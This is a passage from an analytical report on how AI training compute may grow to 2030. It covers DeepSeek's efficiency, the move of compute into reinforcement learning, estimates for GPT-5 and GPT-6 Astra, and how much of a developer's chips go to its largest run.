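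This understates the progress. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on an unusually large amount of text for its size, which takes extra training compute but produces a small model that needs little compute to run. Many of the benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. In September 2026, DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matched V4-Pro's with far fewer active parameters (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)). Fewer active parameters don't necessarily mean less training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens.

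### What DeepSeek did with its own efficiency

V4-Pro took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3. At V3's speed per chip, that would take 7.9 million H800 hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek then used more compute to train separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, partly by RL, and to merge their skills into one model.

DeepSeek became more efficient and also trained a larger model, as Amodei had predicted. But its pre-training compute grew only about 2x a year, half the rate in the 2024 projection, and pre-training V4-Pro still took about a quarter of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. It is unclear how much of this slower growth was a choice, since US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

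V4-Pro is also the best evidence for the view that giant runs are unnecessary. *DeepSeek-V4* puts it about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, with a pre-training run of only 1e25 FLOP. That much compute may be enough for a company content to be a few months behind. The leaders may have needed more to reach the same level first, because a follower knows which abilities are achievable and can learn from methods others have published.

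DeepSeek's work on inference fits Amodei's argument better. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its KV cache. DeepSeek presents this as a way to make longer tasks and longer reasoning practical, so it expects people to use at least some of the saving for more computation. DeepSeek also began to store expert parameters in 4 bits, though on current chips this is no faster than 8-bit arithmetic. It has therefore not yet achieved the further doubling that 4-bit training might bring to the 2024 projection.

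### Forecasts for 2030 after DeepSeek

No forecaster appears to have lowered a figure for 2030 because of DeepSeek. In September 2025, eight months after R1, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still argued that training compute, investment and energy use could keep growing through 2030. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons these trends might change. It did not list more efficient models, although another release like R1 could affect the trends indirectly if it frightened investors for longer than R1 did.

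*Slowdown After 2028* does predict slower growth, and its full title gives the reasons as limits on compute, uncertainty about RL and a shortage of data for mixture-of-experts models. These have little to do with cheap models making large ones unnecessary. DeepSeek did use mixture-of-experts models to save compute, but the concern here is that such models will run out of text to train on.

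## GPT-5 and the shift of compute to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning (RL) that added only about 5% to V3's chip-hours. R1 scored about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). OpenAI was also moving compute to RL. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Until then, each new whole-number version of GPT had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before. The 2024 projection assumed that the largest runs would keep growing about fourfold a year, but OpenAI, a leading developer, had apparently chosen a smaller run for GPT-5.

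### How RL on reasoning tasks works

The model is trained on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. It writes several attempts at each task, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. This cycle repeats with the updated model, often thousands of times.

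*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. In each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, and an attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens. The software scores each attempt and compares the score with the average for the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

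Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score a model's attempts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says scoring is much easier in mathematics and science than in open-ended fields such as writing (The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked*). Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warns that suitable problems may run short, and that nobody knows how well practice in mathematics and coding carries over to tasks without clear answers. The 2024 projection examined the supply of text, images and video, but a training run that is mostly reinforcement learning could use up the good tasks first.

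### How RL uses chips

Pre-training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. RL takes about 8 if the software learns from every attempt: 2 to generate the token and 6 to train on it. Epoch AI's early estimate for R1 fits this rule. With 37 billion active parameters and about 2 trillion generated tokens,

8 × 37e9 × 2e12 ≈ 6e23 FLOP

By this count, generating the attempts is only a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes a much larger share of the chips' time. In pre-training the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model generates text, it has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose that utilisation is 40% while the software trains on the attempts and 5% while the model writes them. For each parameter and token, the relative times are

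6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 for training, and 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 for generation

Generation would then take 73% of the chip time, and utilisation over the whole process would be about 15%. The 5% figure is only illustrative, since it depends on the model, the chips and how many attempts run in parallel. But it shows why RL spends most of its chip time on inference, and why a cluster that spends months on RL may do far fewer FLOP than it would in pre-training. If half the FLOP of a 2e29 FLOP run came from RL at 15% utilisation, the run would need nearly twice as many chip-hours as one at 40% throughout.

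Khatri and colleagues divided their chips into generators, which produced attempts, and trainers, which updated the model. In the arrangement that worked best, the generators ran continuously and received new parameters after every update. The trainers paused only if they got eight steps ahead of the generators. Some attempts therefore came partly from a slightly outdated model, but fewer chips sat idle. The model reached about the same final score with less compute than when the two groups took turns on large batches.

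In reinforcement learning (RL), the chips that generate text have to receive new parameters and send back their output, but unlike chips in a pre-training run, they don't have to exchange data after every small calculation. It should therefore be easier to put them at another site or to use older chips for this work. RL might loosen the tightest limit in the 2024 projection, which was power at a single campus.

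### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more, and gives the fullest explanation in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reasoning methods made post-training much more productive. Tripling post-training compute began to improve models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, while adding far less to the total. For example, if pre-training uses 100 units and post-training uses 1, tripling pre-training raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling post-training raises it only to 103.

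Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about one-tenth of the pre-training compute, and it illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The dollar figures in this example are illustrative. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4, on which xAI spent about $500 million, so GPT-4.5 could have cost more than twice the $200 million in the example. OpenAI also scaled up post-training for GPT-5, so it presumably spent more than $2 million on that post-training. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data, and the saving varies with the benchmark.

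The example also leaves out two large costs, experiments and inference. OpenAI's R&D compute, which includes experiments, probably rose in 2025 even though its flagship run shrank. Toby Ord calculates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from letting them write much longer answers, about 30 times longer in one case. The developer saves on training once but pays for the longer answers every time someone uses the model.

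The saving explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. OpenAI could also have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it had too little time. RL requires high-quality training tasks, which take time to write and collect, and many experiments to find out which tasks and settings work, which take longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So, on this account, OpenAI pushed RL as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a small one to imitate it.

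OpenAI was short of chips as well. Continuing the old pattern would have meant a pre-training run of about 1e27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that this would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. With the standard hardware formula, 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need

1e27 ÷ (200,000 × 989e12 × 0.40) ≈ 1.3e7 seconds

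or almost five months in 16-bit arithmetic, and half that in 8-bit. OpenAI needed many of those chips to serve its users and run experiments, and You said that tying up about half of them for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible". xAI's Colossus was probably the only single site large enough at the time. You also believes that OpenAI was disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which would have made another giant pre-training run less attractive.

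This explanation is inferred from outside OpenAI, but it is consistent and does not require the company to have concluded that larger runs no longer help. GPT-5 was also not unusual in its use of training compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At 5x a year, roughly the trend for the largest runs, compute would have grown about 56-fold over that period. Compute for the best models can grow more slowly because the largest run does not always produce the best model. The 2024 projection concerns the largest run, so a smaller flagship from OpenAI did not refute it, but did weaken the assumption that competition would force every leading developer to train as large a model as it could.

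### How fast RL compute grew

Developers disclose little about RL compute. OpenAI released o3 about four months after its predecessor, o1, and the launch video for o3 included a graph of scores against training compute that showed o3 using ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters didn't explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI argues that it must show RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already solved some 25% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, which no model could do with so little total training compute.

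Ord reads a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 as showing about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew about tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Epoch AI collected figures for three other reasoning models, though it had to estimate parts of them:

| Model | Compute for RL | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 1e20 FLOP | under 0.01% |
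| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 1e23 FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6e23 FLOP | about 20% |

DeepSeek's later figures for R1 put both the cost and the share of pre-training three to four times lower than the estimate. This is a reason for caution about outside estimates for o1 and o3, which rest on even less information. Microsoft and Nvidia also trained their models on examples written by other reasoning models before starting RL, so their low figures are weak evidence of how much RL a developer needs when it has no stronger model to copy.

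Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that all developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning, that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions. That September, Epoch AI cited an estimate that this kind of post-training could grow 10x every four months, or 1,000x a year. The best-documented example of such growth is the step from o1 to o3, but a single jump from a very small starting point is weak support for a trend.

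### Why that growth must slow

Suppose a developer starts with RL at 1% of pre-training, keeps pre-training constant, and multiplies RL by ten every four months.

| Months | Pre-training | RL | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09x |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8x |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5x |
| 16 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2x |

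If pre-training takes 100 units of compute, raising RL from 1 unit to 10 increases the run's total compute by only 9%, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5. If total training compute can grow only 4x a year, it grows about 1.6x in four months, so the step from 100 to 1,000 would take about 15 months instead of four. Later tenfold steps would take about 20 months each. Moving compute from pre-training to RL would not help much, because once RL uses half of the run's compute, it can only double before it uses all of it.

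Epoch AI made this argument in *How far can reasoning models scale*, when o3 was new. It expected RL compute to catch up with the rest of training by about 2026 and then grow at the general rate of about 4x a year. If Ord reads xAI's chart correctly, xAI's RL compute caught up in 2025. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point.

The shift to RL therefore limited the growth of runs only temporarily. While RL used little compute, developers could make much better models by scaling it up without making their runs larger. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, developers can't keep scaling either one without larger runs. Whether they want to keep scaling depends on how much the extra RL improves their models.

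### What more RL compute buys

The most careful published measurements come from Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s, mainly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the scores to an S-shaped curve:

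gain in score = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. If B is 1, for example, returns diminish quickly after C_mid, with a developer getting 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times as much compute and 99% at a hundred times as much.

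Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the model's performance up to 100,000. They also found that training methods have different performance ceilings, so a method that leads after a small run may fall behind in a large one. Doing one sensitive calculation at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

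RL compute brings predictable gains, but for a given model and set of problems, those gains eventually run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also covers a larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this model matched and then passed the smaller one's results with one-sixth of the RL compute. That is a reason to expect pre-training to grow again, since a better base model makes every later hour of RL more productive. These runs are still far smaller than those of leading models, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the longest of them in one hour.

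Ord is much more pessimistic about RL at the largest scale. He compared two graphs from OpenAI's launch of o1. Giving the model 100 times as much inference compute per question raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that RL would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference. The o3 graph is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

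Earlier estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord calculates that the same gain from RL would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. He thinks developers have already made an increase of about that size, and that it at most doubled the cost of training because they started from almost nothing. A second such increase would multiply the whole training cost by about a million. To do this for Grok 4, he estimates, xAI would have to replace every chip in its Colossus data centre with five data centres as large as Colossus.

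Part of his explanation is that RL teaches the model very little per FLOP. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a million tokens. A pass or fail on such a task gives at most one bit of information, so RL would provide something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. *Bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, splits the problem in two:

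bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long attempts reduce the number of samples, and the information in each sample depends on the success rate. An attempt at a task that the model solves half the time gives one bit, but an attempt at one it solves 1% of the time gives only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost certain.

This argument does more to explain why RL needs so much compute than why its returns diminish. If a FLOP of RL always taught the model a millionth as much as a FLOP of pre-training, RL would need far more compute to match pre-training, but each tenfold increase would still add as much as the last. Returns would diminish only if the information per FLOP fell during training. That may happen, because models often learn to write longer attempts and still receive only one score for each. But the value of a bit can also vary, and a correct solution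 to a difficult problem may be worth more to a developer than millions of well-predicted words.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes from longer answers, and that extra inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task the model can already do. But it points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 graphs, and that Ord's slopes depend on only a few data points. Better RL methods can also produce a steeper slope. In comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, their own method had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's. If OpenAI has improved its methods by as much since o1, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's rule would shrink to about 100-fold.

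Epoch AI also argues that the high cost of long answers is temporary. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, another OpenAI model used about 5 million to get the same score. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 5x to 10x a year across many tasks, though benchmarks may exaggerate this because small models do especially well on them.

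Ord's figure of 10,000 is too uncertain to use in a forecast for 2030, since a plausible improvement in methods would change it a hundredfold. His point about compute requirements does not depend on that figure. Developers needed very little compute for their early gains from RL, but they will need much larger runs for further gains. They could do those runs or use the chips for inference instead.

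### GPT-6 Astra and Epoch AI's prediction

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called GPT-6, would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to have many more chips by then, and RL to no longer need only a small amount of compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good text or RL tasks might prevent this increase.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. The company told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was OpenAI's first run on that many chips, but he declined to discuss the model's size or design. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, the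 generation after the H100 (PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026)).

OpenAI has given neither a FLOP figure nor the length of the run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts it at 90 to 120 days without naming a source, so this may be a guess. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do

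100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.40 = 1e20 FLOP/s

or 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP over that time. If most of the run was RL and utilisation averaged only 15%, the total would be 3e26 to 4e26.

GPT-4.5 was probably smaller than any of these figures. Epoch AI treats $500 million as slightly too high a cost for GPT-4.5, and at DeepSeek's cost per FLOP that would buy about 2.5e26 FLOP. This conversion is crude, and the low estimate for Astra is not far above 2.5e26. But OpenAI, which knows the size of both runs, has said that Astra's was the largest, so Epoch AI's prediction was very probably right.

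Its explanation is harder to check because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without giving the share of each. OpenAI may have returned to large pre-training runs or spent most of the increase on RL. Astra is also compatible with You's forecast that nobody would do a 1e27 pre-training run before 2027, because even the highest estimate above includes RL.

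### What counts as part of the run

When pre-training used 99% of the compute, it hardly mattered what else counted as part of a training run. With large-scale RL, the compute total for the same model can vary greatly depending on what is counted.

The attempts that a model generates during RL should count as part of the training run, since the model could not be updated without them. But the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token covers only the update. Leaving out generation would lower Epoch AI's figure for R1 from 6e23 to about 4.4e23 FLOP. The undercount is larger if the developer discards many attempts without training on them, because generating each one takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and its tokens are not counted as training tokens.

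Preliminary models are harder to classify. About two-thirds of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1 went to its forerunner, R1-Zero. If R1-Zero was an experiment, those chip-hours count as R&D compute rather than as part of R1's own run. The specialist models that DeepSeek merged into V4 look more like stages of the final run, since V4 in its present form depends on them.

A similar problem arises when one model helps to train another. Phi-4-reasoning needed under 1e20 FLOP of RL partly because Microsoft first trained it on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Generating that data and training o3-mini also took compute. Epoch AI leaves open whether the training compute of a small model should include that of a larger model that generates its training data. The answer could reverse the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 as a teacher for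 GPT-5, but if it did, and if the teacher's training counts, GPT-5's total would include GPT-4.5's and therefore exceed it.

Counting the teacher's compute in full for every student also produces inflated totals. Suppose a developer trains one teacher with 1e26 FLOP and uses it to help train ten students with 1e25 FLOP each. The developer has used 2e26 FLOP for training, but if each student's total includes the teacher's compute, the ten totals add up to 1.1e27 FLOP.

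Counting only the text that the teacher writes for the student avoids this and is close to the European Commission's rule on synthetic data. But it is hard to apply when models do more than write text. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Those supervising models used compute whenever they checked or scored something, and an outsider who knows only how many chips were used for the run cannot tell whether the supervising models ran on the same chips.

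A projection of what power and chips will allow should count only the work that has to happen during the run. That includes generating the model's attempts during RL and running any models that score them. It excludes the training of a teacher model that OpenAI or anyone else finished the year before, because that training no longer uses power or chips.

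## The share of a developer's compute that one run receives

OpenAI's largest training run so far, for GPT-6 Astra, used more than 100,000 chips, but the company had several times that much computing capacity. The 2024 projection assumed that the best-supplied developer would put most of its compute into a single run. If developers keep most of their chips for experiments and serving users, their largest runs will be much smaller than the supply of power and chips would allow.

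### Where the 26% came from

Epoch AI multiplied two guesses. It supposed that the company with the most capacity would hold 33% of the power in US AI data centres, and that this company would put 80% of its own capacity into one run:

0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 26%

Epoch AI expected US AI data centres to have about 30 GW of power in 2030, so one run spread over several sites could use about 8 GW. It estimated this share at 16% to 40% and also applied it to the chip constraint, but not to the power available at a single campus.

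The 33% was Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. Epoch AI used chips instead of power because it had better data on them. The 80% came from a rule of thumb that a developer should use about as much compute to run a model as to train it. If training the 2029 model takes 1 unit of compute and training grows fourfold, the developer uses 1 unit in 2030 to run that model and 4 units to train the next one. Training therefore gets 4 of the 5 units, or 80%.

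This calculation leaves out experiments and assigns all the training compute to the largest run. Epoch AI acknowledged that some companies might reserve a large part of their chips for inference, but assumed they would first use most of their chips for training and then use them to serve users.

Halving a run's share halves its compute. The developer mostly controls this share, unlike the other multipliers in the hardware formula, because it can move chips between jobs without building anything.

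### How much compute each developer uses

The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are for the end of 2025 and cover research, training and inference. The last column shows each estimate divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's main estimate of the AI compute in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
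|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable ones. The company disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity to a number of chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill came to 1.64 million, very close to the capacity-based estimate. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

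Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's models for business customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gets 46% of the company's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. Meta divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users.

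The world total is uncertain too, because nobody knows exactly how long buyers take to install their chips. If they take two quarters instead of one, about 12 million H100-equivalents were running and OpenAI had nearly 15% of them. Allowing for this, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10% to 15%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20% to 30%. All five developers together probably had less than half of the world total.

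No developer came near the projection's 33%, partly because Epoch AI had counted the compute Google owned, and Google's AI lab can use only some of it. At the end of 2025, 26% of the world's working AI chips would have been about 4.2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity.

### What developers spend on final runs

The assumption that a developer puts 80% of its own compute into one run looks even less realistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers. One of them, OpenAI, spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

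MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their R&D compute spending.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

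The companies did not publish the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the training compute of each model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. They assumed lower utilisation for RL, though their article gives the range as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges like these. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because developers pay for compute some months before a model comes out.

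MiniMax's 22.6% share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This lower estimate is probably too low, since the R&D total still includes what MiniMax spent developing Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high, because its R&D figure covers only the compute it bought from outside suppliers.

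Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments than OpenAI because followers can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. Three companies are too few to show whether they were right, but all three spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs.

Final runs' share of spending also understates their share of compute. Some experiments fail, some can't start until others finish, and chips sit idle in the meantime, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs.

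There is a further difficulty in comparing these figures with the projection's 80%. Denain and Wu measured shares of a year's spending, while the 80% is a share of the chips in use during the run. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2024 was $6.8 billion, so its final runs took about 7.4% of the year's compute spending. If all of that had gone to one run of 100 days, the run would have occupied

7.4% × 365 ÷ 100 ≈ 27%

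of OpenAI's average capacity while it lasted. This is a generous estimate, because the $500 million paid for several models. It is also only a rough one, because OpenAI's capacity was growing so quickly that an average for the year means little. Even so, it is only a third of what the projection assumed.

A more recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counts each as 2.53 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 250,000. The date of the run is not public, so its share of OpenAI's compute is uncertain. The share would be 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or about 7% by the middle of 2026 if OpenAI's compute continued to grow fourfold a year. Either figure would be higher if OpenAI also used chips at other sites to generate attempts for RL.

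### A worked example

Take a developer with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. If all of them worked on one run for 100 days, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, they would do

1.74e6 × 1.979e15 × 0.40 × 8.64e6 ≈ 1.2e28 FLOP

The table shows how much smaller the run becomes at lower shares of this one developer's compute. The 26% here is therefore different from the projection's 26%, which is a share of all AI capacity. The last column gives the total compute the developer would need to complete a 2e29 FLOP run in the same 100 days.

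| Share given to the run | H100-equivalents used | Size of the run | Total needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87,000 | 6e26 FLOP | 580 million |
| 26% | 450,000 | 3e27 FLOP | 110 million |
| 50% | 870,000 | 6e27 FLOP | 58 million |

If the run received 80% of the developer's compute, as in the projection, it would reach 9.5e27 FLOP. All these figures would be half as large in 16-bit arithmetic, and smaller still if the run were mostly reinforcement learning.

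If one run received 5% of a developer's compute, a run of 2e29 FLOP would require the developer to have 580 million H100-equivalents, about 36 times as many as the world had in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have to increase its compute 3.2x a year for five years to reach that number by the end of 2030. With a share of 26% it would need 2.3x a year, and with 50% about 2x. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025. A low share would therefore not rule out such a run by 2030, but it would require growth close to the recent pace for five more years.

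### Spending and the competition from inference

Spending on compute has continued to rise steeply. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned |
| Anthropic | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | about $19 billion by September |

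Anthropic's figure for 2026 comes from its filing for a stock-market listing. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, the company reported that its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of this in the third quarter.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 3x growth in spending would buy nearly 4x growth in compute. But by May 2026, the rental price of a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and companies that rent at current prices would lose most of that gain.

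Prices rose because customers wanted more computing than developers could supply. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record investment was not providing enough compute to meet demand. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. One might expect a developer to take chips away from research and training to serve these customers.

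Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Part of this split is Tom's Hardware's estimate, because Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not publish a breakdown.

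Keeping so many chips for R&D was expensive, so Anthropic evidently expects a great deal from that work. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, a ratio of almost 7 to 1. The company says it had more demand than it could serve, so each dollar of compute it used for research may have cost it several dollars in sales. The exact loss is unclear because additional customers might have paid less than existing ones.

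The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to R&D fell between 2024 and 2025. Denain and Wu's figure of $5 billion for R&D compute in 2024 would be nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's cloud bill that year, close to the projection's 80%. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference. Its spending on R&D compute still grew, to about $8 billion, because its total compute spending more than doubled. Inference can therefore take a larger share without forcing a developer to shrink its training runs.

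xAI gave up training capacity more directly. It agreed to rent out all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for them, more than twice its whole compute bill for 2025. xAI had enough chips for a larger run but preferred to sell the use of many of them to a competitor.

Developers' own staff are a new source of demand for compute, as they increasingly leave programming and other research work to AI models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Usage can't double monthly for long, and OpenAI has not said how much of its compute the agents use. Because inference for staff counts as R&D, a developer could report a rising R&D share while giving a smaller share of its compute to final runs.

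### How far the share could rise

Training runs can grow faster than a developer's total compute for a while, because they now take a small share of it. Suppose a developer's compute grows 3x a year and the share it gives to its largest run rises from 5% to 20% over two years. The share doubles each year, so the largest run grows 6x a year. Once the share stops rising, the largest run can grow only 3x a year.

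Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% and whose compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, world chip production would limit their growth, and continuing at 4x a year would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year.

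Epoch AI's projection assumed that one run would receive too large a share of a developer's compute, so a run on that scale now depends on developers having more total compute than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI's internal forecast is a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the 8 GW run projected for 2030 would take two-thirds of OpenAI's 2027 capacity.

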